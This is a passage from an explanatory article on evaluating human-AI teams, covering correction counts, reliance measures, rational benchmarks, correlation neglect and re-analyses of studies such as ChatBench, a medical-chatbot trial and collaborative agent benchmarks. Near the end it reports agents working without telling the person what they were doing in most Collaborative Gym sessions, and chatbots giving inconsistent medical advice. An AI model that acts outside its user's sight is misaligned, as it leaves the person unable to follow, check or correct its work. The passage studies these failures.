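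| Spinal X-ray | 78.8% | 77.8% | 88.2% | 45 | 9 | 9.4 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 76.9% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 954 | 251 | 3.4 |

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies. Algorithmic Correction held in all seven, but Human Correction failed in the four without synergy, where the AI was the stronger member. The team fell just short in the inflammation study, where 22 more correct answers out of 4,480 would have put it ahead of the AI.

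Campagner and colleagues call the four failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI wears down people's willingness to correct it. The counts don't fit that explanation well, because people in these four studies deferred too little. If they had been too deferential, they would often have given up a right answer for wrong advice. They did so in only 9% to 15% of the cases where they could have, and they rejected right advice in 59% to 84% of the cases where they needed it.

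A simpler explanation is that synergy gets harder to achieve as the AI gets stronger, even if people work with it equally well. For example, someone who ignores the AI completely meets Human Correction only if they are more accurate than the AI, and people who mostly keep their first answers are in nearly the same position.

Both studies with a real AI showed synergy, but only one of the five with a simulated AI did. Seven studies are too few to establish a pattern, but one is plausible. Researchers decide where a simulated AI makes its mistakes, so those mistakes may lack the clues that helped the colorectal endoscopists. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, comes from seven orthopaedists reading only 12 images, which is very little evidence about other images. The table also lists 288 decisions for that study, far more than the 84 expected if each orthopaedist read each image once.

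The method also requires recording the person's answer before they see the AI's, and the ECG study suggests that this order can change the result. Cabitza and colleagues randomly divided 44 ECG readers into two groups. Those who answered before seeing the AI's diagnosis reached 63% to 69%, below the AI's 70%. Those who saw the diagnosis together with the tracing reached 82% to 83%. The later re-analysis includes only the first group, so its finding of no synergy applies to that protocol and not to ECG reading with AI in general. Nobody can fill in the eight patterns for the second group, because its readers gave no unaided answer.

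Finally, the method reduces every answer to right or wrong. With two possible diagnoses, a person and an AI who are both wrong must have given the same answer, but with ten, they may have given different wrong answers, and the final answer may be a third. The theorems' rule about keeping shared answers then no longer matches the patterns exactly. The counts also give every error the same weight. An evaluator can fix that by making separate tables for patients with and without the disease, then applying the weights chosen at the start for each kind of error.

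### Why appropriate reliance doesn't settle the question

Many researchers judge teams by appropriate reliance instead. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a common definition of this as people's ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Campagner and colleagues turn this into two conditions. People must accept correct advice more often than they reject it (011 exceeds 010), and reject incorrect advice more often than they accept it (101 exceeds 100).

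The conditions for appropriate reliance look much like the correction conditions but compare different pairs. They compare what people did within the cases where the advice was right, and separately within the cases where it was wrong. Synergy depends on a comparison across the two kinds of case, and therefore also on how often each occurs.

A team can meet both conditions for appropriate reliance and still do worse than the AI alone. In an invented example, the AI and the person disagree 120 times, and the AI is right in 100 of those cases and the person in 20. The person accepts the AI's advice in 60 of the 100 cases where it is right and rejects it in 15 of the 20 where it is wrong, which satisfies both conditions. The team gets 75 of the disagreements right, while the AI alone would have got 100.

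It is also not necessary for synergy. In the colitis study, participants who started out wrong rejected right advice 345 times and accepted it 174 times, which falls far short of the first condition. The human-AI teams still achieved synergy, because participants rejected wrong advice 494 times and the AI corrected them more often than it misled them (174 times against 141).

Appropriate reliance does imply synergy under some extra assumptions, for example if 100 and 010 are equal and people keep their shared answers. Perfect reliance, where people reject no right advice and accept no wrong advice, also guarantees synergy if they keep their shared answers and each member is sometimes right when the other is wrong. But real teams are rarely close to perfect, so a good reliance score can't replace comparing the team with the AI alone.

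A reliance score also can't separate bad judgement from bad luck, which takes a benchmark for what the person could have known.

### What each bad pattern suggests changing

If 010 is the largest problem, people are rejecting advice they should take. Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that misplaced reliance can have several causes. People who misjudge the AI's overall accuracy may only need to see its record on new cases. Those who can't tell which answers are good may need better explanations, or a procedure that makes them think before deciding. In the ECG study, showing the AI's answer at the start was associated with much better results, so the timing is worth testing too.

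People may also weigh errors differently from the evaluator, in which case the scoring may need to change. The expert endoscopists in the colorectal study accepted wrong advice more readily than the non-experts, particularly when the AI wrongly reported an adenoma. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that the experts preferred a false alarm to a miss, which is reasonable for a doctor.

A high count of cases coded 100 means that the AI's advice is leading people to abandon right answers. Persuasive explanations are a likely cause. In the MRI study, heat maps made radiologists more willing to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Possible remedies include having people practice on examples of the AI's errors, asking for their answer first, and withholding the AI's advice when it is likely to be wrong.

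Remedies for 100 and 010 can work against each other. *Human-AI Complementarity* cites studies in which contrastive explanations, which set out the case for different answers, reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. The evaluator should therefore recount all eight patterns after any change.

Making an answer final whenever the person and the AI agree would prevent 110, but it would also prevent 001, so the evaluator should compare the two counts first. This rule would have saved 16 right answers and lost 10 in the X-ray study, but saved 15 and lost 52 in the colitis study.

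Another option for disagreements is to bring in a second person. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, in *Five Degrees of Separation* (2025), describe a protocol in which the first reader never sees the AI's answer. If the two disagree, a second reader judges the case and the majority wins. With H as each reader's accuracy and A as the AI's, and assuming that their errors are independent, the expected accuracy is:

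HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the protocol is right 89.6% of the time. The second reader is needed for 32% of cases, so 1,000 cases take about 1,320 human readings. Assuming independence is optimistic, since difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. The paper reports 87% for the knee MRIs, 89% for the X-rays and 85% for endoscopy, and the protocol did best in all three. But it uses two people on the hard cases, so a fair test would also compare it with two people working without the AI.

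None of these changes reduces the 000 count much. When the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer, no disagreement prompts them to look again. Reducing the count requires new information, such as another test on the patient, or an AI that makes different mistakes from the people it works with.

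## Estimating how well the team could have done

Counting who corrected whom shows where a team lost right answers, but not whether it could have kept them. The knee MRI radiologists rejected right advice 238 times and wrong advice 202 times. If something in the scans or the AI's output distinguished the right advice from the wrong, the radiologists missed it and could have scored much higher. If nothing did, their best option was to follow the AI every time, and training could not have helped them beat it. The team's 3-point shortfall is the same in both cases, so to interpret it, an evaluator needs an estimate of the best score the team could have reached.

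### Oracle selection

The simplest ceiling is oracle selection, the accuracy of a hypothetical team that picks the right answer whenever either member has it. In the knee MRI data, both members started with a wrong answer in 83 of 1,548 decisions, so this team would score 94.6%, about 17 percentage points more than the real team.

This ceiling is too high because nobody knows in advance who is right. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. They are both wrong a quarter of the time, so oracle selection scores 75%, but nobody who saw only their answers could expect to score more than 50%.

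The same gap appears in real data. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, oracle selection would have scored 77.8%, 8.9 percentage points more than the AI alone. Choosing between the two answers by confidence improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points.

Oracle selection is still a useful quick check. If it scores barely more than the AI alone, no method of choosing between the two answers can help much. To beat oracle selection, a team has to produce something neither member had, such as a third answer or a more confident probability. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proves a version of this for yes-or-no predictions. Under common scoring rules, a combined probability that always stays between the members' own can't outperform whichever member did better on each case. But suppose a disease has a 50% chance of being present before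 any evidence is considered, and a doctor and an AI with separate evidence each put it at 70%. Their evidence together supports about 84%.

### The rational benchmark

A fairer ceiling is the score an ideal decision-maker would reach with the information the team had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman, defines it in three steps:

1. The *baseline* is max(H, A), which the team could get by always following its better member.
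2. The *rational benchmark*, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer. This decision-maker knows how often each member is right on cases like this one, and submits whichever answer has the better expected score.
3. The *value available*, Δ, is R minus the baseline. It is the largest synergy the team could expect from choosing between the two answers.

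Real people can fall short of R by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it on the wrong cases. To separate these, Guo and colleagues imagine an ideal decision-maker who has to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person but can choose which ones. If Rₘ is that decision-maker's score and B is the real team's score (T in the earlier formulas), then:

- reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / Δ
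- discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / Δ

The two add up to the share of the available value that the team failed to capture. A total above 1 means the team did worse than its better member.

In an invented example, a person and an AI each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 scans. They agree on 800 and get 720 of those right. They disagree on 100 clear scans, where the AI is right 90 times, and on 100 blurred scans, where it is right 30 times.

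| Who decides | Follows the AI on clear images | Follows the AI on blurred images | Disagreements settled correctly | Accuracy on all scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80.0% |
| AI alone | 100 | 100 | 120 | 84.0% |
| Ideal decision-maker | 100 | 0 | 160 | 88.0% |
| Ideal decision-maker with the team's reliance | 80 | 0 | 144 | 86.4% |
| Real team | 60 | 20 | 120 | 84.0% |

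The available value is 88 − 84 = 4 points. Reliance loss is (88 − 86.4) / 4 = 0.4 and discrimination loss is (86.4 − 84) / 4 = 0.6. The two losses sum to 1, so the team captured none of the available value, even though it scored 4 points higher than the person alone. Oracle selection would score 92%, which is 8 points above the team, but 4 of those points were unattainable.

Estimating R from real data is harder, because the evaluator has to work out how often each member is right on each kind of case. In many experiments every case is a different text or image, so an ideal decision-maker fitted to the data learns who was right on each case, which is oracle selection again. Guo and colleagues treat the resulting estimate as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases, find the better member for each group, and use held-out data to check that the groups aren't too small to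 be reliable. An evaluator should report both bounds, since the gap between them shows how uncertain the estimate of R is.

### Three experiments re-analysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, with various kinds of help from an AI. Always following the AI would have beaten the human-AI teams in every condition, and the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own performance. This left almost no room for synergy whatever the researchers showed people, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying it. But it could still be used to compare kinds of help. Telling people the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them heat maps of the important words, while reliance loss was similar.

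The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from a law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. The teams achieved synergy in every condition but captured only a small part of the value available. Nearly all of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions. The original researchers suspected that explanations had caused over-reliance, and people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of the loss. A general warning to trust the AI less would therefore probably have helped little.

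In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's prediction immediately, and others made their own first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy. The re-analysis found that those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have helped people follow the AI about as often as they should, but not to choose the right cases in which to follow it.

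These results come from the upper bound, so some of the discrimination loss is errors that nobody could have avoided. Guo and colleagues report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. The framework also assumes that the team submits either the person's answer or the AI's, so the formulas don't cover someone who estimates a house price by settling on a figure between the two.

### Why confidence can't guarantee synergy

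It would be convenient if a team could get close to its ceiling with a simple rule, such as following whichever member is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no rule of this kind is safe. Their theorem assumes that:

- the questions have yes-or-no answers, and the score is plain accuracy;
- each member gives a calibrated probability, so that of all the cases a member puts at 70%, 70% turn out to be a yes;
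- a fixed rule turns those probabilities into an answer and uses no other information;
- the rule has to work however the members' predictions relate to each other and to the truth.

Under these conditions, a rule that never does worse than the *less* accurate member must always follow the same member, except that it may switch when the other member is completely certain. Any other rule, including averaging the probabilities, will do worse than both members in some situations.

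An invented set of 180 patients shows how. Each member takes each role equally often.

| One member's probability of illness | The other's | Patients | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 33% | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 100% | 120 | 120 |
| 100% | 33% | 20 | 20 |

Both members are calibrated. For instance, each gives 80 patients a 75% chance of being ill, and 60 of those patients are ill. Alone, each makes 30 errors and is 83.3% accurate. But if the team follows the more confident member, it calls all 40 patients in the first row ill, because 75% is further from 50% than 33% is. Its accuracy then falls to 77.8%. Averaging gives the same result, since the average of 75% and 33% is just above 50%. Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing such a situation for any rule that sometimes overrules each member.

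Anyone with a record of past patients could avoid this problem. They would notice that whenever one member gave 75% and the other gave 33%, the patient was healthy, and they could classify all 180 correctly. The theorem doesn't apply to them because they know how the two sets of predictions are related. It also doesn't apply to a doctor who can look at the patient and see why the AI might be wrong. The rational benchmark includes both kinds of information, so it can be well above the baseline even when no rule based on confidence alone is safe.

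The theorem is about guarantees, so it doesn't imply that confidence rules usually fail. Peng and colleagues also don't settle the case of more than two possible answers. If the score is squared error instead of accuracy, averaging the probabilities never does worse than the worse member. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) adds assumptions about how confidence relates to accuracy and shows that rules based on confidence then beat both members only if the correlation between the members' errors is below a threshold, which it derives. This result covers combining finished answers, not discussion that leads to a new one.

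### Correlation neglect

Suppose 0.1% of patients have a disease, and a doctor and an AI each flag 70% of those who have it and 1% of those who don't. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If the doctor and the AI rely on separate evidence, a patient with both flags has an 83% chance. But if the AI only repeats the doctor's reading of the same scan, the chance is still 6.5%, and a doctor who treats the AI's flag as an independent opinion will be far too confident. Treating the AI's advice as independent evidence when it rests partly on what the person already knows is called *correlation neglect*.

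Six researchers, five of them at MIT, studied it in two papers in 2026. The first, *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, models a person who estimates a number and loses the square of the error. The person weighs each source correctly by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance, but ignores the overlap. The expected loss is:

1/T + 2λτA/T²

- τ0 is the precision of what everybody knows beforehand.
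- τH is the precision of the person's own evidence.
- τA is the precision of the AI's evidence.
- T is τ0 + τH + τA. (It isn't the team's score here.)
- λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. It runs from 0 to 1, or to τH/τA if that is smaller, because the AI can't share more evidence than the person has.

The first term is the loss if the two sources were independent. The second is the extra loss from overlap, both because the AI has less to add and because the person counts the shared part twice. The person alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τH), and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(τ0 + τA).

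Let τ0 = 1 and τH = 4, so that the person working alone has a loss of 1/5 = 0.2. With an equally good AI, τA = 4 and T = 9, and the team's loss is 1/9 + 8λ/81. The team does worse than the person alone when λ is above 0.9. With a much better AI, τA = 16 and T = 21, and the team's loss is 1/21 + 32λ/441. In this case λ can't exceed 4/16 = 0.25. The AI working alone has a loss of 1/17, or about 0.059, and the team does worse than that when λ is above about 0.15.

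| AI's precision | Overlap λ | AI alone | Ideal use of both | Person who neglects overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.055 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.066 |

Neglecting the overlap does little harm in the first and third rows, where the person and the AI each share at most half of their evidence. In the last row, the AI already has everything the person knows, so even an ideal decision-maker can't do better than the AI alone. The person who neglects the overlap still does far better than the 0.2 they would get alone, so an evaluator who measured only augmentation would call this team a great success.

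More generally, in this model even a weak AI helps this person if λ is below one half, but it can do harm if λ is higher. An ideal decision-maker would never do worse than the AI, so the only reason in this model to remove the person is the person's mistake.

### What online workers did

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapted the model to yes-or-no decisions. They also added trust, the weight a person gives the AI's evidence as a fraction of the ideal weight. They tested the model on ChatBench, an existing data set of online workers' answers to multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b and answered again. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 of the study's 643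 workers, all from cases where the AI had committed to an answer.

Accuracy rose from 61.2% before the AI's help to 82.4% after it. To estimate trust, Kong and colleagues measured how strongly the correctness of the final answers depended on the worker's evidence and on the AI's. They based the worker's evidence on stated confidence, and the AI's on how often it got the same question right in up to 50 attempts. Workers gave the AI's evidence about 0.285 of the ideal weight (confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322).

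Using a quarter of the ideal weight hurt the team's performance much less than one might expect. The researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule followed GPT-4o in about 92% of disagreements, while the real workers did so in 70%.

| Accuracy | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
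| AI alone | 88.4% | 78.7% |
| Workers with the AI | 85.1% | 79.5% |
| Simulated rule | 87.7% | 78.1% |

With GPT-4o, the rule scored 2.6 points higher than the real workers but still didn't beat the AI alone, so confidence and the AI's record on each question were not enough to produce synergy. With Llama, the workers scored 1.4 points higher than the rule, probably because they could read the AI's reasoning. People can beat a benchmark calculated from less information than they had, and an evaluator who sees this happen should add the missing information to the benchmark.

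The workers never saw the AI's 50 attempts. Someone who reads one fluent answer can't tell whether the AI would give the same answer every time or half the time. Some of the apparent distrust may be reasonable caution about an AI whose record they didn't know. Hullman and colleagues identified the same problem in experiments that tell participants too little.

The study is weak evidence about correlation neglect. Using their preferred method, the researchers estimated an overlap of only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so workers had little information to count twice. The overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. The data rule out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but the estimate of how much they perceived was about a third with one method and all of it with another. A better test would use a task with high overlap, such as radiologists and an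 AI reading the same images.

### What each diagnosis suggests changing

High reliance loss suggests that people misjudge how good the AI is overall. Showing them its record can help, but it can also lower the team's score if the overlap is high, because people who trust the AI more also give more weight to evidence they have already counted. In Kong and colleagues' model, a weak AI can harm a person who ignores overlap and gives its evidence full weight once the overlap, λ, passes 0.5. At the trust level they estimated, that threshold rises to about 0.86. Some distrust can therefore protect people from double-counting, so an evaluator should check that the team's score rises along with its trust in the AI.

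If discrimination loss is the larger problem, people need to know how reliable the AI is on each kind of case. In the invented example, telling them that the AI does badly on blurred images would recover all of the available value. In practice, such a simple clue may not exist. Xu and colleagues showed people their AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, on the items where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. They got better at accepting good advice, gaining 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct. But there was little sign that they got better at catching bad advice, because their 5.3-point gain where the AI was wrong was not statistically significant.

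When overlap is high, the team needs different evidence. A developer can train the AI to predict what people miss, which in the MIT model improves the team even if the AI gets no more accurate. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* found that merely prompting a language model to do this is less dependable. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) shows how to measure the usable information one member has that the other's decisions don't reflect, which helps an evaluator choose between AI systems. The interface can also help. Zewe (2026), in *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, describes a radiologist who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation of a wrong diagnosis. The display could show the AI's uncertainty at that point and prompt the radiologist to look for another source.

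When the value available is close to zero, better displays and training can't produce synergy, so the remaining choice is who decides. If the AI is the stronger member, it should decide alone where the rules allow it. If the AI is weak and mostly repeats what the person knows, the person may do better without seeing its advice. Peng and colleagues' exception suggests a middle option, in which one member decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. The guarantee requires complete certainty, which people claim more often than they should, so the evaluator should check how often those corrections are right.

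## Scoring conversations and long tasks

Counting corrections and calculating a rational benchmark both require separate answers from the person and the AI on every case, which conversations often don't provide. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a physics problem may never form an answer of their own, and the chatbot's reply depends on how they ask. An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, may work for hours and make thousands of small choices, with no single piece of advice for the person to accept or reject. Agents can also produce work faster than anyone can check it, so the team is limited by the person's time.

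### Separate abilities for working alone and with AI

Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, try to measure how well people work with a chatbot separately from how well they work alone. Like Kong and colleagues, they used the data set that Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) describe in *ChatBench*. Their version covers 667 people and 396 multiple-choice questions. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer.

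People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone 71% and Llama alone 39%. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16.

Raw averages are a poor guide to individuals here, because people answered different questions and only three of them alone. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's abilities and the questions' difficulties together. The chance of a correct answer is:

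1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Each person has two abilities in the model, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. Each question has two difficulties, because a question that is hard for people alone may be easy with a chatbot. If a question has difficulty 0 in both conditions, someone with θ = 0.2 and κ = 1.3 has a 55% chance of answering it correctly alone and a 79% chance with AI.

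This model predicted held-out answers better than a model with one ability per person. Solo ability and ability with AI had a correlation of 0.34, which rose to 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone. The higher figure deserves more weight because three answers are a poor measure of ability. It implies that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variation in ability with AI, so a person's solo record is a useful but rough guide to how well they will do in a team with AI.

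Less skilled people gained the most from AI. Riedl and Weidmann report that AI narrowed the skill gap by 59%, but that figure measures the fall in variance. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as ability, fell by about 35%. Highly skilled people also had less room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

Riedl and Weidmann suspect that working well with AI depends partly on theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows. They had a language model rate people's messages for signs of it, such as pointing out a mistake. Higher ratings were associated with better results when people worked with AI, and less clearly with better results when they worked alone. The evidence that the link is stronger with AI is weak, because the interval for the difference barely excludes zero, and includes zero under some other reasonable starting assumptions. They also acknowledge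 that a well-specified request may get a better reply whether or not its writer thought about what the AI knew.

### Whether people did more than copy

People could have gained 24 points just by copying a good chatbot. Riedl and Weidmann offer several reasons to think they did more:

- People improved even on questions that the AI usually got wrong alone.
- Those who did well with AI on these questions also tended to do well on the ones it could solve, with a correlation of 0.80.
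- When people answered first and the AI's usual answer differed in correctness, the share of their own right answers that they kept and the share of the AI's right answers that they adopted added up to 1.47. Someone who switched 60% of the time regardless of who was right would keep 40% and adopt 60%, a total of 1.

All three depend on how one measures what the AI can do alone. The 71% and 39% figures match results that Chang and colleagues got by making the models reply with a single letter, so the models could not write out their working. They also let the models answer freely, as chatbots normally do. The table shows their results averaged over the five subjects, weighted by the number of questions in each. The figures for people alone differ slightly from 55.5% because they cover a different set of answers.

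| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 58% | 61% |
| AI alone, single letter | 71% | 39% |
| AI alone, free text | 87% | 64% |
| People who went straight to the AI | 78% | 69% |
| People who answered first, then used the AI | 78% | 73% |

People using GPT-4o scored 7 points higher than GPT-4o alone did when limited to answering with a letter, but 9 points lower than it did when answering in free text. The free-text score is the fairer comparison because people used the model as an ordinary chatbot. The synergy with GPT-4o therefore seems to come from restricting the model's answers when it was tested alone.

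On average, the Llama teams scored higher than either people or Llama working alone. But Llama was at least as good as people at mathematics and physics, while people were much better at moral reasoning (79% against 49%). Giving the moral questions to people and the rest to Llama would score about 70% without any teamwork, roughly the same as the teams.

The single-letter scores also weaken the evidence from questions the AI "couldn't solve". GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school mathematics questions right when answering with a single letter and 85% in free text, so it could solve many of them in a conversation. A later test in the paper avoids this problem by using the free-text scores. On questions that the person and the AI would each probably get wrong alone, teams did 4.6 points better than they would have by following the more accurate member (interval 0.9 to 8.1). This is the study's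 best evidence that conversation adds something, although the gain is much smaller than 24 points.

Transcripts from Chang and colleagues show why a solo score is a poor measure of what the AI contributed. They disabled copying and pasting, so people had to type the question themselves. Only 34% of conversations followed the pattern a benchmark assumes, in which the person restates the question, the AI answers and the person submits that answer. Some people ended up with wrong answers to questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 solo attempts. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong one in 21%, often after the person left out something important.

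An evaluator relying on the solo score would count all of these as rejections of correct advice. A better method is to read the transcript and record whether the right answer appeared and, if so, whether the person submitted it.

### One-way advice compared with conversation

Riedl and Weidmann also re-analysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) with 1,621 participants. Some answered law school admission questions; they saw an AI's answer, its confidence and sometimes an explanation, but couldn't reply to it. Others judged whether reviews were positive or negative.

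| | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Law school test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 87.7% | 81.5% | 58.2% |
| AI alone | 84.0% | 84.0% | 65.0% |
| People with AI | 91.2% | 88.9% | 69.3% |
| Change for people when the AI was right | +6.3 points | +11.3 points | +24.7 points |
| Change for people when the AI was wrong | −10.9 points | −13.2 points | −14.2 points |
| Estimated synergy on similar questions | 3.6 (1.0 to 6.6) | 4.8 (1.0 to 7.2) | 4.2 (−2.1 to 9.9) |

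The teams did better than either the person or the AI alone on all three tasks, but they did worse than people alone on all 23 questions that the AI got wrong. All of the gain came from questions the AI got right, so the same people would do worse with an AI that made more mistakes.

The last row treats the questions as a sample from a larger set. The interval for the synergy on the law school test then includes zero, because the test had only 20 questions and the AI got seven of them wrong. The synergy may be real, but 20 questions are too few to establish it for this kind of reasoning in general.

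Riedl and Weidmann take the contrast with ChatBench as a sign that conversation works differently from one-way advice. That is plausible, but the AI counted as wrong for different reasons in the two experiments. When the AI was wrong in Bansal's experiment, participants always saw the wrong answer. In ChatBench, the AI could fail a question in its solo test and still give the right answer in the conversation. The AI systems and tasks also differed. A fair test would randomly assign people to chat with an AI or to see a fixed answer from the same AI, on the same questions.

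GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024. Current models are far stronger, so the gains of 24 and 16 points don't apply to them.

### Where medical conversations broke down

Asking for medical advice is harder than passing on an exam question, because the person has to decide which facts to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about an illness. Participants chose what to do, from caring for themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

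The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
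| AI named one during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User named one at the end | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| AI alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User chose the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group was better at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups didn't differ significantly in choosing the right action. Since the control group had its usual sources, the study compares chatbots with what people would otherwise use.

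The table shows that users left out information when they consulted the AI, and that some of the AI's correct suggestions did not make it into the final answer. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The AI's advice was also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the AI correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

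The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in the users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users were barely better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. An AI that asked about missing symptoms would help with the information users leave out, and making clear which possibility matters most would help them choose among the suggestions.

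The fall from about 95% to under 34.5% probably exaggerates how much the conversation hurt performance. When tested alone, the AI received a complete description written with doctors' help, which no patient would provide. An answer also counted as right if any condition it listed was relevant, which favours long lists, and users named only 1.33 conditions on average. Neither objection explains why the control group did better, because the researchers scored it the same way.

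The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the results don't show how people would do with current models. But better medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the problem, because the models already had most of the knowledge these scenarios required.

### Benchmarks for open-ended work

A travel plan or a literature review has no single right answer, so evaluators have to judge its quality. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gives a person and an agent a shared workspace where both can edit, search and send messages at any time. It scores whether the team finishes, how good the result is, how evenly the two take the initiative and how satisfied the person is.

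In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with an agent based on GPT-4o. For 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews, users preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone. But the autonomous agent received only the initial request, while the team could also use everything the person said later. The traveller's preference is a reasonable objective for a holiday, but for a data analysis it would be safer to have experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. The study also didn't test people working alone, so it can't show whether the teams did better than people would have done without the agent.

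Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as agents working without telling the person what they were doing. Every team still finished its task, because people stepped in. A score for the finished product would not have reflected this extra effort.

*Kolab* (Hayati, Setiani and colleagues, 2026) recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations for 115 hours while they used agents, mainly Claude, on problems from their own jobs. The professionals used 65.9% of the 692 labelled AI outputs unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. These figures show how people used the outputs but don't measure their quality, because someone may adopt an output without checking it.

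People gave somewhat lower ratings to sessions in which they and the agent worked in parallel more often. In a small test by Shao and colleagues, by contrast, 70% of participants preferred being able to act at any time over taking turns. Both findings may be right, because being free to interrupt is different from having to manage two streams of work. Harder tasks may also have led to both more parallel work and lower ratings.

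Kolab's benchmark tests whether AI models can predict these reactions. The models' predictions of people's satisfaction correlated only weakley with the actual ratings, at 0.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.38 for GPT-6, and models tended to predict high ratings too often. Developers therefore can't yet replace people's ratings with a model's predictions, and even perfect predictions would measure satisfaction rather than success.

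Other new benchmarks vary the agent or the amount of human involvement. *RealCLI* (2026) tests command-line agents on both completing tasks and collaborating. Across 33 configurations, agents with similar task success could differ in how well they collaborated. *HAS-Bench* (2026) has five settings, ranging from an agent working alone to a person who leads and calls on the agent when needed. This design is promising because an evaluator can see what each increase in human involvement adds.

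### Counting human attention

Two agents that are about equally accurate on their own can take different amounts of people's time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 equal pieces of work.

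Reviewing is only part of the work a person does with an agent. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely watched their agents work and spent their oversight time afterwards, verifying the output, adjusting it and prompting the agent again to fix problems. A fair count of human attention therefore includes time spent writing instructions, answering the agent's questions, checking and reworking the output, and repairing faults that surface after delivery. Waiting should count only if the person can't do anything else in the meantime.

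In an invented example, a developer has to deliver ten software changes, and each fault that surfaces later takes three hours to repair.

| | No agent | Agent, quick check | Agent, careful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code or instructions (hours) | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Checking (hours) | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rework before delivery (hours) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Changes per hour at delivery | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.11 |
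| Faults that surface later | 1 | 3 | 1 |
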